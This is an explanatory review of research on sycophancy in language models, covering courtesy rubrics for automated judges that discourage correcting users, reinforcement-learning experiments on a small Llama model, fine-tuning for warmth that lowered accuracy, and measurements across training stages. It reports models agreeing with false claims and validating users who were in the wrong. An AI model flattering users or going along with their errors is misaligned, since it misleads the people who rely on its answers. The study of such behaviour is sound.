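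Whether the user understands a hedged correction matters most when a misunderstanding could be dangerous. *The Risk of Polite Misunderstandings*, a review of research on politeness, concludes that these misunderstandings are especially likely in such situations, such as flying a plane in an emergency or helping a patient choose a treatment. If a user is about to mix bleach with another cleaner, an assistant can thank them for asking, but it shouldn't say that the mixture "may not be ideal".

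## Automated judges and whether the penalty reaches the model

An automated judge is a language model that rates responses in place of a person. It has no face to lose, so a correction can't offend it, but it may still give corrections lower scores if its instructions treat contradiction as impolite. Whether the rater is a person or a model, a penalty for corrections matters only if training passes it on to the assistant.

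### How courtesy became a rule against correcting

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for agreement in human choices. They also tested whether telling an automated judge to value something harmless, such as courtesy, would make it reward sycophancy. They searched 3,602 values from a catalogue based on real conversations with AI for those most likely to have this effect.

Claude Sonnet 4 screened the values, first estimating how much more sycophantic an assistant would become if its judge gave each one too much weight. The researchers kept 200 of the riskier values, favouring common ones. They then showed Claude 20 pairs of replies, each with one sycophantic and one appropriate reply, and asked which a judge who strongly prioritised a given value would prefer. Claude chose the sycophantic reply in 18 of the 20 pairs for courtesy, and in 11 even for safety.

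These counts may exaggerate the problem. The prompt explained how each value could lead to sycophancy and mentioned that one reply in each pair was more sycophantic. Claude had therefore read a description of the bias before predicting what a biased judge would do.

From the 50 values with the strongest results, the researchers selected 20 that covered a range of meanings, including empathy, supportiveness, social harmony, courtesy and professional courtesy. Claude Opus wrote a grading rubric for each. The instructions it was given didn't mention sycophancy, but several of its rubrics discouraged correcting the user. Under the courtesy rubric, a great response "never contradicts or embarrasses the user". Under the social harmony rubric, the best responses "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

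Claude Opus thus treated contradiction as discourteous in itself, much as Brown and Levinson treat it as inherently face-threatening. But the courtesy rubric also penalises responses that fail to soften disagreements, which implies some disagreement is acceptable. A judge that took "never contradicts" literally would still prefer reply D, which goes along with the brain myth, to reply B, which thanks the user and then calls the claim false.

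Each value also had a "suppressed" rubric that rewarded its opposite. For courtesy, that rubric rewarded blunt honesty, with corrections delivered "without softening language". The courtesy rubric penalises reply B's verdict, and the suppressed rubric penalises its thanks. The experiment compares deference with bluntness and doesn't include a judge that rewards firm corrections in kind words.

### What the model learned from its judges

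The researchers used these rubrics to train Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small model from Meta. It wrote eight responses to each prompt, and another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored them from 1 to 5 under one of the rubrics. The researchers converted each score to a reward r between 0 and 1. Their training algorithm, GRPO, then compared each response with the other seven:

advantage = (r − average r of the group) / standard deviation of r in the group

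Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two of eight replies to the brain question correct the myth and score 2, while six go along with it and score 4. The corrections get an advantage of about −1.7 and the others about +0.6. If the judge had given the corrections a 3, the advantages would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the gap. A judge that scores corrections slightly lower can therefore discourage them as strongly as one that scores them much lower, provided the eight replies don't differ much in other ways.

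After 1,000 training steps, the researchers tested each version of the model on about 3,300 messages designed to elicit unwarranted agreement. Versions trained with the emphasised rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time on average, compared with 36.93% for those trained with the suppressed rubrics. The 2.95-point gap is small, but the emphasised rubrics led to more inappropriate agreement for all 20 values. The gap was largest for supportiveness (5.98 points) and was 3.97 points for social harmony.

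Because the suppressed rubrics reward the opposite of each value, the gap combines the effect of emphasising the values with the effect of suppressing them. A version trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately 37.89% of the time, which suggests that emphasis added about two points and suppression removed about one. This split is uncertain because the neutral figure comes from a single training run and has a margin of error of about 1.6 points. Professional courtesy was one of only two emphasised rubrics with which the model scored clearly higher than the neutral version on the researchers' seven-step scale of agreement.

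The gap was still growing when training ended. It was 0.34 points after 10 steps, 1.07 after 250 and 1.66 after 500, so longer training might have widened it further. But most of the unwarranted agreement didn't depend on the rubric. Even when the judges rewarded correction, the model agreed inappropriately about 37% of the time. A model this small may lack the information needed to recognise many of the false claims, and rewarding corrections can't easily make up for that.

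### Values picked at random

The researchers chose values that they expected to cause sycophancy, so the 2.95 points are weak evidence of the effect of a typical rubric. When they repeated the experiment with 20 randomly sampled values, the direction of the effect depended on the value. Emphasising self-expression or context-awareness increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasising realistic expectations or intellectual objectivity reduced it.

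The wording of the rubrics probably explains the difference. The self-expression rubric rewards making users feel "understood and validated", while the intellectual objectivity rubric rewards correcting factual errors directly. This suggests that developers could prevent some of the problem by checking whether a rubric for a pleasant quality also rewards agreement.

Two of the random rubrics come closer to rewarding softening alone. The physical comfort rubric rewards gentle, considerate framing, and the emotional stability rubric penalises confrontational phrasing when a gentler approach was available. Neither includes an instruction to favour the user's opinion. The separate effects of these two rubrics would be more relevant to softening than the overall gap, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't discuss them individually. They present the experiment as evidence that judges' instructions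 can cause sycophancy, and caution that it doesn't show how often this happens in deployed systems.

### Training a model to be warm

An assistant can also learn to be gentle by imitating examples, without anyone rating its responses. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o write warmer versions of 3,667 chatbot responses from conversations donated by users. They told it to keep the meaning and facts the same, so the intended change was like the one from reply A to reply B. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o itself, to write in this warmer style.

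The warm models nevertheless made more mistakes than the originals. Their error rate was 8.6 points higher on medical questions, 8.4 on questions about common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. Across all questions, the increase was about 7.4 points, and it rose to 11.9 when the user also expressed sadness.

The difference was about 11 points when the user stated a false belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding "I think the answer is London." Avoiding contradiction may explain why the difference was larger in these cases, but it doesn't easily explain the extra errors on trivia questions where the user hadn't suggested an answer.

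Several checks point to warmth as the cause. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, neutral style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the 7.4-point increase to 7.0. A general loss of ability doesn't explain the increase either, since the warm models did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

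Training on softened examples can therefore make a model less accurate, even when the examples are supposed to keep the facts intact. Some rewrites may have changed the facts, since the researchers compared only 50 of them with the originals. They also defined warmth broadly to include validating language, empathy and informality, and their measure gave higher scores to text that sounded like a friend than a stranger. A polite professional who thanks someone for a question may not sound like a friend, so the results are a stronger warning about friendly personas than about the small courtesies in reply B.

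Prompting a model with the same instructions to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects than training it to be warm, but accuracy still fell by up to 14 points for one model when users stated false beliefs. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as responses from skilled therapists, though they haven't tested whether this would preserve accuracy.

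In 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o's personality because of concerns about sycophancy. The reversal alone doesn't show how much users' ratings contributed to any sycophancy, because training on ratings and training for a friendly persona could both make a model more agreeable.

### Before and after preference training

If raters' dislike of contradiction were the main cause of sycophancy, models should become much more sycophantic once training on preferences begins. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this in three models whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. The models first learned from large amounts of text, then from example responses they imitated (supervised fine-tuning), and then from pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

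The researchers tested each copy in three ways. The first test measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in mathematics or medicine when a user insisted on a wrong one. The second measured how often it agreed with an opinion the user had stated. The third used Cheng and colleagues' measures of social sycophancy, such as validation and indirectness.

| Test | Model | Initial text training | After imitating examples | After preference training |
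|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
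| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

In all nine comparisons, the model's score before preference training was at least 92% of its score afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points. On the test most similar to standing by a correction, two of the three models gave in less often after preference training. The largest late increase came from a final stage of reinforcement learning with rewards based on verifiable answers. OLMo 3 sided with users' opinions 81.8% of the time after preference training and 93.5% after this final stage.

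The 92% figure somewhat understates the effect of preference training. On the opinion test, a model that ignored the user's views would agree with the user about half the time. Tülu 3 scored 34.8 points above that level before preference training and 42.0 points above it afterwards, so about 83% of the excess was already there. The high starting score also left little room for an increase, and a model given preference training earlier might have learned the same behaviour from it. The results therefore can't show how much sycophancy preference training could have caused on its own, only when the sycophancy appeared.

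### Vaguer replies after preference training

The overall scores also leave out changes in wording, specifically in indirectness and framing. Yang and colleagues asked the models for advice on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and scored the replies for validation, indirectness and framing. The social sycophancy score in the previous table includes only validation from these posts.

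| Model | Validation, before → after | Indirectness, before → after | Accepted framing, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 61.4% → 51.7% | 73.0% → 69.2% | 89.0% → 90.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 74.0% → 87.6% | 65.8% → 83.9% | 87.7% → 70.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 55.6% → 51.1% | 67.2% → 82.8% | 92.5% → 91.0% |

Preference training made OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 much less direct. OLMo 3 also became more validating and questioned the poster's account more often. This resembles a move from reply D towards a warmer version of the hedged reply C. But when OLMo 3 had to give a one-word verdict on each post, it sided with the poster 88% of the time before preference training and 91% afterwards. It may have learned to raise doubts about posters' accounts without becoming more likely to say they were wrong.

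This pattern fits the preference datasets, where Cheng and colleagues found a slight lean towards indirectness but none towards accepting the user's framing. Raters' preference for politeness may therefore affect how an assistant words a challenge more than whether it makes one. However, SmolLM3 became slightly more direct.

Even indirectness increased more when OLMo 3 learned to imitate examples than during the preference training that followed. Its rate on these posts rose from 7.9% to 65.8% in that earlier stage. Human replies to the same posts were indirect only 4.2% of the time, so the models weren't just copying Reddit users' manners.

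### Why three small models don't settle the question

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may matter more than raters' preferences. They looked for a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing, then measured how strongly different training texts produced it. Examples for imitation and preferred responses produced it to a similar degree on average, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many examples for imitation.

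However, the pattern may reflect cheerful language as well as sycophancy. The highest-scoring datasets included mathematics problems, including one about the cost of taking three children to a swimming pool. The researchers note that high-scoring texts often contain named people and words such as "glad" and "fun". Preferred responses scored higher than rejected ones in all three models, so the preference data favoured the pattern even where the models' test scores didn't rise.

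The number of training examples also doesn't reliably predict their influence. Training a model to imitate examples teaches it many things at once, while training on preference pairs focuses on the difference between two responses. If that difference is often directness, a relatively small number of pairs could noticeably change the model's style.

Human raters may also have influenced the examples themselves. Many were written by larger AI models that had already gone through preference training. If human raters had trained the larger models to avoid blunt corrections, the smaller ones could have learned to do the same by imitation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. As a preliminary check, they scored a separate dataset of human preferences and found that it produced the pattern less strongly than either kind of training data. That measurement has the same weakness as the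 others.

The study measured the overall effect of preference training and did not separate the effect of human judgments from that of automated judges. It also covered only methods that train directly on existing pairs. InstructGPT's method differs because a biased reward model could keep influencing new responses. The growing gap in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment shows that repeated scoring can strengthen a bias, though their scores came from a judge with a rubric, not a reward model trained on human choices.

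Model size may matter too. The three models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. A larger model would probably recognise more of its users' mistakes, so preference training would have more chances to affect whether the model corrects them, and how politely.
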